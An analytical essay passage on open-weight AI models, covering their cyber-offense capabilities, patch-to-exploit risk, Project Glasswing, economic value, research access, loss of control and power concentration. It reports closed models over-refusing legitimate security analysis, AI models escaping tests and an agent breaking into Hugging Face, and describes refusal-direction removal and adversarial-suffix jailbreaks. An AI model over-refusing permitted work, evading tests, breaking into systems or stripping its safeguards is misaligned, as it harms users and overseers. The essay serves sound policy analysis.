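Open-weight models took roughly five months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. If software makers release a patch within a month, five months is enough to protect most systems, and another five would add little. If they take three months, another five would cut the share of systems still exposed by two-thirds, though no delay helps systems that nobody updates.

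A published patch can reveal a flaw to attackers, but the calculation assumes they have to find it themselves. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this for Epoch AI with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes patches for its Firefox browser before most users receive them. For about $1,000 of computing power, GLM-5.3 turned such patches into an attack that could read files on a user's computer when they merely opened a web page.

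According to the Russian news site LINUX.ORG.RU, the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, and took the model 12 to 48 hours each time. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome, but failed.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it updates itself. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between a fix and the release containing it, whereas businesses typically take many weeks or months to patch their systems. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is public, attackers will therefore probably be able to use each new patch to develop an exploit before slow organisations install it.

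### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before Moonshot released the weights. Their main test was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. A model is told about a vulnerability and scores points for how far it gets towards a working exploit. An exploit at the highest level lets the attacker run any program on the target.

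The other test used the same simulated company network that AISI had used for earlier open-weight models. The table includes some more precise figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
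| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They called their results preliminary, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

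Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get much less help from those models than the testers did. In July an attacker could choose between Kimi K3, which was weaker but attempted everything, and a stronger American model that would often refuse. Vetted defenders could use the stronger models with fewer restrictions, which put them in quite a good position.

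Open-weight models were also better at defensive work than their exploit scores suggest. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. The tests and the rival models differed, so the comparison is rough.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did badly on exploits because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, which Anthropic filters to remove advanced hacking. Whether Moonshot did this is disputed, and it may have put less effort into security. Such filters don't stop developers from training a model on hacking directly. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities, and Axios reported that, of the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on ExploitBench.

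GLM-5.3 largely ended the favourable position that existed in July. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Project Glasswing and first access for defenders

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

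After a month, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox that autumn.

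Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. The table shows the status of its findings on 2 November, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The projects had patched only 12% of the reported vulnerabilities. Many of the reports were recent, and some of the unpatched ones may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check. But the main obstacle to patching is a shortage of people. In May, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project, often unpaid) asked Anthropic to slow down.

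VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than two months earlier. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated six as minor.

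The figure of 217 is probably too low, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and publication usually follows a patch. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without appearing in the public count. Outsiders therefore cannot measure the most important part of the programme. Months earlier, Schneier had objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* to this secrecy and to the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

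VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the patches arrived in time. The roughly 1,650 findings marked as duplicates are more worrying. VulnCheck attributes them to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If other defenders can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

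### The organisations left outside

Access grew slowly compared with the need for it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, the programme would have covered about one in a thousand.

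Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. Companies without access could not use the model to check their own code, although attackers might soon have a comparable one.

The best reason for starting with so few organisations is that other people rely on their software. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the June members could affect more than 100 million people, and the members' patches protect every customer who installs them. But organisations usually have some software of their own, and no Glasswing partner will find the flaws in it. Businesses outside the group could still use Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model anyone could buy, and they patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

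In August, Anthropic offered open-source developers $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who could prove they qualified, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, so defenders who first gained access in October had no head start, unlike the original partners, who had several months.

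Z.ai gave its security partners only a two-week head start with GLM-5.3. Maintainers needed about that long, on average, to patch one serious bug, which leaves users no time to install the patch.

### Why defenders want models they can run themselves

Microsoft and others argued in a July 2026 letter that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed it, if Amazon's signature counts for its cloud division. Even organisations with privileged access to a closed model evidently see some value in open ones, though most also have commercial reasons to support open weights.

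The best example came a week before the letter. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in by an AI agent that reached some internal data and credentials. OpenAI then announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company's complaint that the providers' guardrails blocked these requests. The security team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers to go through more than 17,000 log records, according to The Stack. This also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data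 inside the company.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its preference for one is unsurprising, but other defenders have also had trouble with closed models. Krell, a security specialist, told SC Media that newer closed models increasingly block legitimate analysis, so Krell still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3 is also claimed to have fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to handle, but SiliconANGLE (2026) traces that claim to a single developer.

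Closed developers can reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance. This works for a company whose security team applies before it needs help. It is less useful to a small organisation that discovers an intrusion outside working hours and hasn't been verified, or to one that isn't allowed to send its logs to another company.

The Hugging Face case supports having a good open-weight model available, but not necessarily publishing the most capable ones. The team needed a model that could read logs, and GLM-5.2 did so even though it couldn't complete any exploits at the highest level on ExploitBench. Defenders trying to find flaws before attackers have a better reason to want a frontier model, but they could use a hosted one if the developer gives them access.

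Saxe thinks wide access favours defenders because they outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and can check software before releasing it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI, since they can already get into almost any organisation with older techniques. This is a good point about the best attackers, but it is weaker for everyone else, because a capable open-weight model would help unskilled criminals most. Saxe acknowledges that attackers can fine-tune open-weight models to be more useful for hacking than closed models.

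### Attackers need one flaw, defenders must repair them all

Having more defenders than attackers doesn't help much if each defender has to protect everything. If an organisation has n serious flaws and repairs each in time with probability q, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one flaw remains = 1 − qⁿ

If software has 50 flaws and defenders have a 98% chance of repairing each, there is still a 64% chance that at least one remains. A model that finds more flaws increases the number known to both attackers and defenders, and defenders keep up only if they also get better at repairing them.

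In autumn 2026, the maintainers of the free operating system Alpine Linux updated their copy of GitLab, a program for managing software projects, after GitLab fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity rating. The same flaw remained in another component, which they discovered only after an attacker had tried to use it, according to *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026). They rebuilt the server. A month earlier, attackers had begun using a different GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026).

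In October, the security company Wiz used AI to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Dowling (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the patch. None of these cases has a known link to open-weight models, and few of the recorded crimes involve them.

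A single flaw rarely gets attackers everything they want, so the rule that they need only one is also too simple. Each further step risks setting off an alarm, and defenders need to notice only one step to detect the attack. If an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one, they detect it about 65% of the time. The network test that Kimi K3 completed had no active defenders, so it doesn't show how often such a model would get caught.

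In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) makes a similar point about the Firefox attack, which also requires someone to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Lambert, who defends open models in the newsletter Interconnects, had written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. After October's run of critical flaws, Lambert largely stands by this, though nervously, and now expects the software industry to face a period of expensive repairs.

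Lambert's prediction has held up so far, but two or three months with GLM-5.3 is a short test. Attackers need time to adopt new tools, and victims may not discover an intrusion for months. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expect defenders to be overwhelmed in the near term, because AI lets attackers find and use flaws faster than organisations can patch them.

### How far the open-source comparison goes

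The letter also claims that open-source software shows that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Supporters of open source often argue that if enough people read the code, someone will notice each mistake. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a flaw that had been present in releases for 12 years.

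These cases show that publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it carefully enough. They don't show that closed code is safer, since Mythos also found serious flaws in every major operating system, including closed ones. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) draws the more useful lesson that open-source security takes sustained investment. Public code lets outsiders look for flaws, as Anthropic did when it searched more than 1,000 projects, but someone still has to write the patches.

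AI may also reduce the advantage of developing software in public. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about such a flaw into a working exploit, which makes the secrecy less effective. Projects can respond by releasing patches faster, but many are already short of people.

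The comparison is weaker still for model weights, which are harder to fix than source code. A programmer who finds a mistake in source code can correct the line and let others check the change. Researchers who find that a model helps with attacks can describe what it does, but they usually can't say which of its parameters are responsible. They can retrain the model, but then they have to test it again, because retraining may have changed something else.

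An attacker also has no reason to install a corrected version of a model that will build exploits, because those exploits endanger other people. The owner of a web server, by contrast, wants a flaw patched because it puts the owner at risk.

Transparency should work better for faults that harm the model's own users. If outsiders discover that an open model leaks private data or follows instructions hidden in an email, a hospital that runs it has a strong reason to install a corrected version. The letter's comparison is reasonable for these faults, although a fix to a model is harder to make and check than a fix to source code.

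## What does society gain from open weights?

The clearest gain from open weights is cheaper AI, although most of the savings economists have estimated were hypothetical when they made the estimates. Open weights also benefit privacy, independence and research, but these gains are harder to quantify. *Beyond the Binary* inferred the economic value of open weights from studies of open science and open-source software, because few people had measured it directly.

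### Price and performance

The developer of a closed model sets the price of access, because only the developer and its chosen partners can sell it. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. In autumn 2025, customers could get GPT-5, a closed model, from two companies and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, from 16.

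Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared prices on the marketplace OpenRouter that summer. The average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open models. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science.

Newer tests on specific tasks show even larger differences. CTI-REALM asks a model to write rules for detecting cyberattacks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. In these runs, the models could work for longer than the benchmark normally allows. Under the normal limit, the best open and closed models scored equally well, but the open ones were still far cheaper.

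*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment and found that only three offered the best performance available for their price. Two of the three were open-weight, GLM-5 at $2.07 for the whole test and GLM-5.1 at $3.73. GPT-5.5 cost $38.60, and at least one cheaper model did as well or better.

The most capable open-weight models are less of a bargain. The table gives figures from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) for the cost of running one standard set of tests in July 2026.

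| Model | Weights | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3 was cheaper than the closed models nearest to it in ability, but it was the slowest model in the comparison and used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. The cheapest model was closed, so some of the low prices that people credit to open weights come from ordinary competition between companies.

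### Current use

OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Together these shares imply that a closed token cost roughly ten times as much as an open one.

Spending is probably a better guide than token counts to what customers value. By November, software agents accounted for 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so much of the traffic is repeated text. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the marketplace, concluded that people mostly use open models for high-volume, lower-value tasks and closed models for high-value tasks.

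OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models. Vercel runs a similar service, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open models' share there rose from 11% in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August. Large companies, which often buy directly from a model's developer, have adopted open models more slowly. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put open models at 13% of business workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. A year later, Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026) found that they were still far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in heavily regulated industries.

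Some companies have already saved money. AT&T cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56% by sending employees' queries to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* adds that AT&T plans to hold employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat by using more open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Taboga mentions that the start-up Lindy saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

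But open models have mostly added to total use instead of replacing closed models. Taboga estimates that use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, while their share fell from 64% to 23%.

### The $25 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue's widely quoted figure of $24.8 billion is an estimate of what customers could have saved in 2025 by switching to open models. For each week of that summer, they took every closed model on OpenRouter and looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated:

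saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)

For example, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Moving all such use to open models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending mainly on how they chose among the better models. They then applied the median to the whole market:

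70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

The market figure is an extrapolation from Menlo Ventures' estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year. Nagle and Yue also tried two larger market estimates. Across the three estimates and savings rates from 57% to 80%, the totals ranged from $20 billion to $48 billion. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, so these totals depend on its customers being representative of the whole market.

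The more serious assumption is that benchmark scores measure what customers want. Customers may also pay for reliability, for a supplier they can hold liable, or to avoid rebuilding software around a different model. Nagle and Yue accept this, and present their $25 billion figure as a measure of both what such hidden factors are worth and what customers lose through ignorance and habit. If customers had good reasons for their choices, much of that sum could be saved only by giving up things they valued.

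They also estimated that open models were already saving people only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, by calculating what users would have paid for the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. People used open models much less then, and closed developers already sold cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Savings are presumably much larger now, but nobody seems to have repeated the calculation with 2026 data.

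Both estimates leave out the pressure that open models put on closed developers' prices. If open models had lowered closed prices by 5%, customers in a $35 billion market would have saved about $1.7 billion, more than Nagle and Yue's highest figure for direct savings. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. Closed developers also compete with one another, so it is hard to know how much of the price cuts to credit to open weights. In The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers at a business conference credited both open models and cheaper closed ones with keeping their bills down.

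*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that when open models catch up with closed ones, customers gain value equal to 18% or 49% of annual spending on paid models, depending on customers' assumed sensitivity to price. It also predicts that closed models then lose their value faster, so their developers collect a smaller part of the benefit they create and have less reason to invest. So far there is little sign that this has reduced investment.

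### If only older models were open

Society would probably keep much of the economic gain if only models well behind the frontier could be open. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, while closed models made the fewest errors. In the cancer test, GLM-5 scored 0.322 and its successor GLM-5.1 scored 0.325, so customers would have lost almost nothing by using the older version.

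Suppose, using invented figures, that customers spend $100 on AI: $60 on tasks that a year-old model can do, $25 on tasks that need one of today's best open models, and $15 on tasks that only the best closed models can do. If an open model saves 70% wherever it is good enough, customers can save $59.50 today. If every open model had to be a year behind the frontier, they could save $42, about 71% of today's savings. The true share depends on how much people spend on tasks that need a recent model.

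The closed models' large share of spending suggests that customers care about having the best model. A delay in releasing open models would cost customers more at this end of the market, because the newest closed models would then compete only with one another. Kimi K3 was 57% cheaper to test than Claude Fable 5, and without an open model of that quality, Anthropic would have less reason to lower its prices. The rule would also limit some defenders and researchers who need to run the most capable models on their own machines.

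### Running a model on one's own machines

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. The same applies to a law firm or a government ministry. Keeping data in-house was one reason Hugging Face's security team used an open model to investigate the break-in of July 2026.

Zeng, Qin and colleagues reported in *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (2025) that more than 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's open models within a few months. They thought this was too fast. The models can give plausible but wrong answers. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its data on site, but the data isn't necessarily safer, because the hospital becomes responsible for securing the system and many are poorly equipped to do that.

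Closed providers can meet part of the demand by promising in a contract to store data in a certain country or to delete it. Taboga points out that regulated organisations often want such a contract, with a company they can hold liable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. But a contract isn't enough for an organisation whose rules forbid any transfer of data.

Privacy is a better reason than price for most organisations to run a very large model themselves. At the rental price assumed earlier, the 20 chips needed to hold Kimi K3 cost $1,440 a day. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so leaving aside the charge for input, an organisation that needs fewer than 96 million output tokens a day would pay more to run its own copy. It would also need engineers to run it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) notes that open weights replace a provider's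 fees with the costs of computing, maintenance and checking the results.

Small models are much easier to run locally. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a rescue drone, which can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre and has to keep working when the connection fails. This is a good argument for open weights in general, but not for publishing frontier models, which are far too large for a drone.

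### Adapting models to smaller languages

An open model lets people add a language without paying for the whole training run. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, took a Qwen model that Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens and trained it on about 100 billion more from Southeast Asian languages, or about 0.3% of the original amount. Few governments could afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

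Tse and colleagues list adapting models to neglected languages as a benefit of open weights, but do not test how much it helps. Closed models also work in many languages, and some closed developers let customers fine-tune them. The advantage of open weights should be greatest for languages that large companies ignore, but those languages often have the least text to train on.

Cheap weights also don't remove the need for chips, electricity and skilled staff. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI. Open models could help there, mostly by making hosted services cheaper, but they would meet only part of the need.

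### Swapping one dependence for another

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it overnight, as Claude's users did in June 2026, but a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. This protection matters because many businesses depend on a few suppliers. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a developer of open models.

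The obvious objection is that the best open models are Chinese. In July 2026, American companies sent about 58% of their OpenRouter tokens through Chinese models, triple the January share, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models handled at least 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November.

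How much this matters depends on where the model runs. Chinese law can require Moonshot to help the country's intelligence services, which is a serious problem for anyone who sends confidential data to Moonshot's servers. But the law doesn't give Moonshot access to a copy that someone else runs in Ohio. Nagle and Yue found that organisations often confuse using a developer's service with running the weights themselves. Some governments have acted against the services. Australia, for example, barred DeepSeek products from federal systems in February 2025. Taboga recommends different rules for remote services and locally hosted weights.

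Local hosting doesn't remove every risk. A Chinese model may avoid subjects that Beijing censors, and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour by reading the weights. Users also depend on the developer for new versions. If China's draft export controls stop Alibaba from publishing the next Qwen, users can keep the old one, but it will fall further behind newer models. They are still less dependent than users of a closed service, which the supplier can switch off.

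American companies could reduce the dependence by using American open models. In early December 2026 the best of these, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. For many ordinary tasks, that extra lag is probably worth accepting to get a supplier they trust more.

### Research that needs the weights

Researchers can test how a model behaves without its weights, but they need the weights, or special access from the developer, to see what happens inside it or to change it directly.

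*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is a good example. As a model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, which they could remove from any set of activations x:

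x′ = x − (x · r) r

Here r has length 1, and x · r measures how far x points in that direction. The models rarely refused harmful requests after the researchers removed the direction, and refused harmless ones after they added it. This finding helps explain why safety training is so easy to undo, and outsiders could not have made it with a closed model.

The discovery also gave everyone a way to remove refusals with little compute and no further training. Heretic, the project that received a legal notice from Meta, automates a version of this method. Research on open weights has therefore made open models harder to protect, though developers are probably better off knowing how weak their safeguards are.

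Findings on open models can also apply to closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used small open models to search for strings of apparent nonsense that made the models obey harmful requests. They improved each string by calculating how changing each part of it would affect the answer, a calculation that requires the weights. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, though rarely on Claude. Developers of closed models learned that their models shared the weakness, but attackers learned this too.

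Some important discoveries began with closed models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. They also found the effect in open models, but it was weaker. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, which made it much easier for outsiders to study the cause.

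A closed developer could let selected researchers inspect its models on its own servers. This would allow much of the same work with less risk, but the developer would decide who gets access and might turn away its harshest critics. It could also retire a model before anyone had repeated the experiments done on it. Public weights avoid both problems. Weights alone aren't enough for research on how training data shapes a model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a training run without the data and code.

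Many of these studies used models well below the frontier, so a publication ban covering only the strongest models would still allow most of this research. But to study problems that appear only in very capable models, outsiders would have to wait for an open model with the same problem or rely on what closed developers tell them.

### Does openness make loss of control more likely?

Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend and people can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their list of risks from open weights because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

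There is a reasonable case for their position. The best-known escapes from tests in 2026 involved closed models, including Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The most capable models exist inside companies before anyone else can use them, so a dangerous tendency may well appear there first. Open weights also let outsiders look for such tendencies and develop ways to correct them.

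Amodei takes the opposite view, partly because nobody can withdraw an open model. A flawed one may be running on thousands of machines whose owners don't know about the problem or don't care. Some owners may train it to act without supervision. An open model could also start running elsewhere by downloading its own weights, which a closed model would have to steal.

The lack of evidence doesn't count for much either way. No AI system is known to have escaped human control and caused large-scale damage, so there are no cases to compare. Smaller incidents with private copies might never become public, for the same reasons that most misuse of open models doesn't. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also has a commercial interest in leaving this risk out.

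The framework itself describes accidents that come close to loss of control. For example, a flaw in a popular model spreads to everything built on it, and Tse and colleagues count the ability to game monitoring after release as one such flaw. A model with that flaw would be hard to control in one company's data centre and much harder to correct in thousands of independent copies, so Amodei's argument seems stronger for models that can act on their own for long periods. For weaker models, the benefit of outside scrutiny probably matters more.

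### Open weights and the concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights think the greatest danger is that only a few companies or governments will have powerful AI. Brookings warns that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they could shape regulation to keep competitors out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group that controlled the strongest systems might not need them.

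Publishing the weights would at least end that group's exclusive access. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could use the same model to find security flaws or check the government's claims. A secret loyalty would also be harder to build into a model that outsiders could examine, although they might still miss it.

But whoever has the most computing power also gains the most from an open model. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed* that openness alone does little to spread power, because a few large companies still control the computing, data and routes to customers. A simple calculation shows the problem:

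advantage = (leader's output per chip ÷ rival's) × (leader's chips ÷ rival's)

Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and a rival has 200. The company's closed model does twice as much useful work per chip as the rival's, so its total advantage is 2 × 1,000, or 2,000 to one. If the company publishes the model, the rival can use it too, and the advantage falls to 1,000 to one. With a model the size of Kimi K3, which needs 20 chips per copy, the company could run 10,000 copies and the rival ten.

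Ten copies may still be enough for some purposes. A newspaper doesn't need as much computing power as the government to discover that a minister lied. But in a contest that depends on volume, such as flooding a network with attacks, the leader would keep most of its advantage. The leader can also use every improvement that others publish while keeping its own best model private.

Some evidence suggests that open models have made the market less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 for companies selling access to language models. That is like going from about two equal competitors to about five, though the index doesn't show who owns the chips.

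The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 suggests that open releases can also hurt smaller developers more than large ones. From 15 to 17 July, shares in Zhipu (Z.ai) fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, fell by 17%. Alphabet lost 6.5% and Microsoft 0.5%. Taboga attributes the difference to large companies' data centres, popular products and relationships with customers, which a rival's free model doesn't take away. Company earnings and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also moved prices that week, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the release.

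Open weights are also an unreliable protection against concentrated power because powerful organisations decide whether to publish them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to a developer. Companies therefore publish mainly for long-term strategic reasons, such as winning customers from the leader, and those reasons can disappear once a company takes the lead. A government that wanted exclusive control of AI could also order its developers to stop publishing. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would be a weak defence against systems several years newer.

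Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. A government could, for example, guarantee access for its courts, its legislature and outside auditors without publishing the weights. This would avoid giving the same capabilities to criminals, but it only works if those in power honour the arrangement. Public weights protect people even when their government doesn't cooperate, as long as those people have enough chips to run the models.
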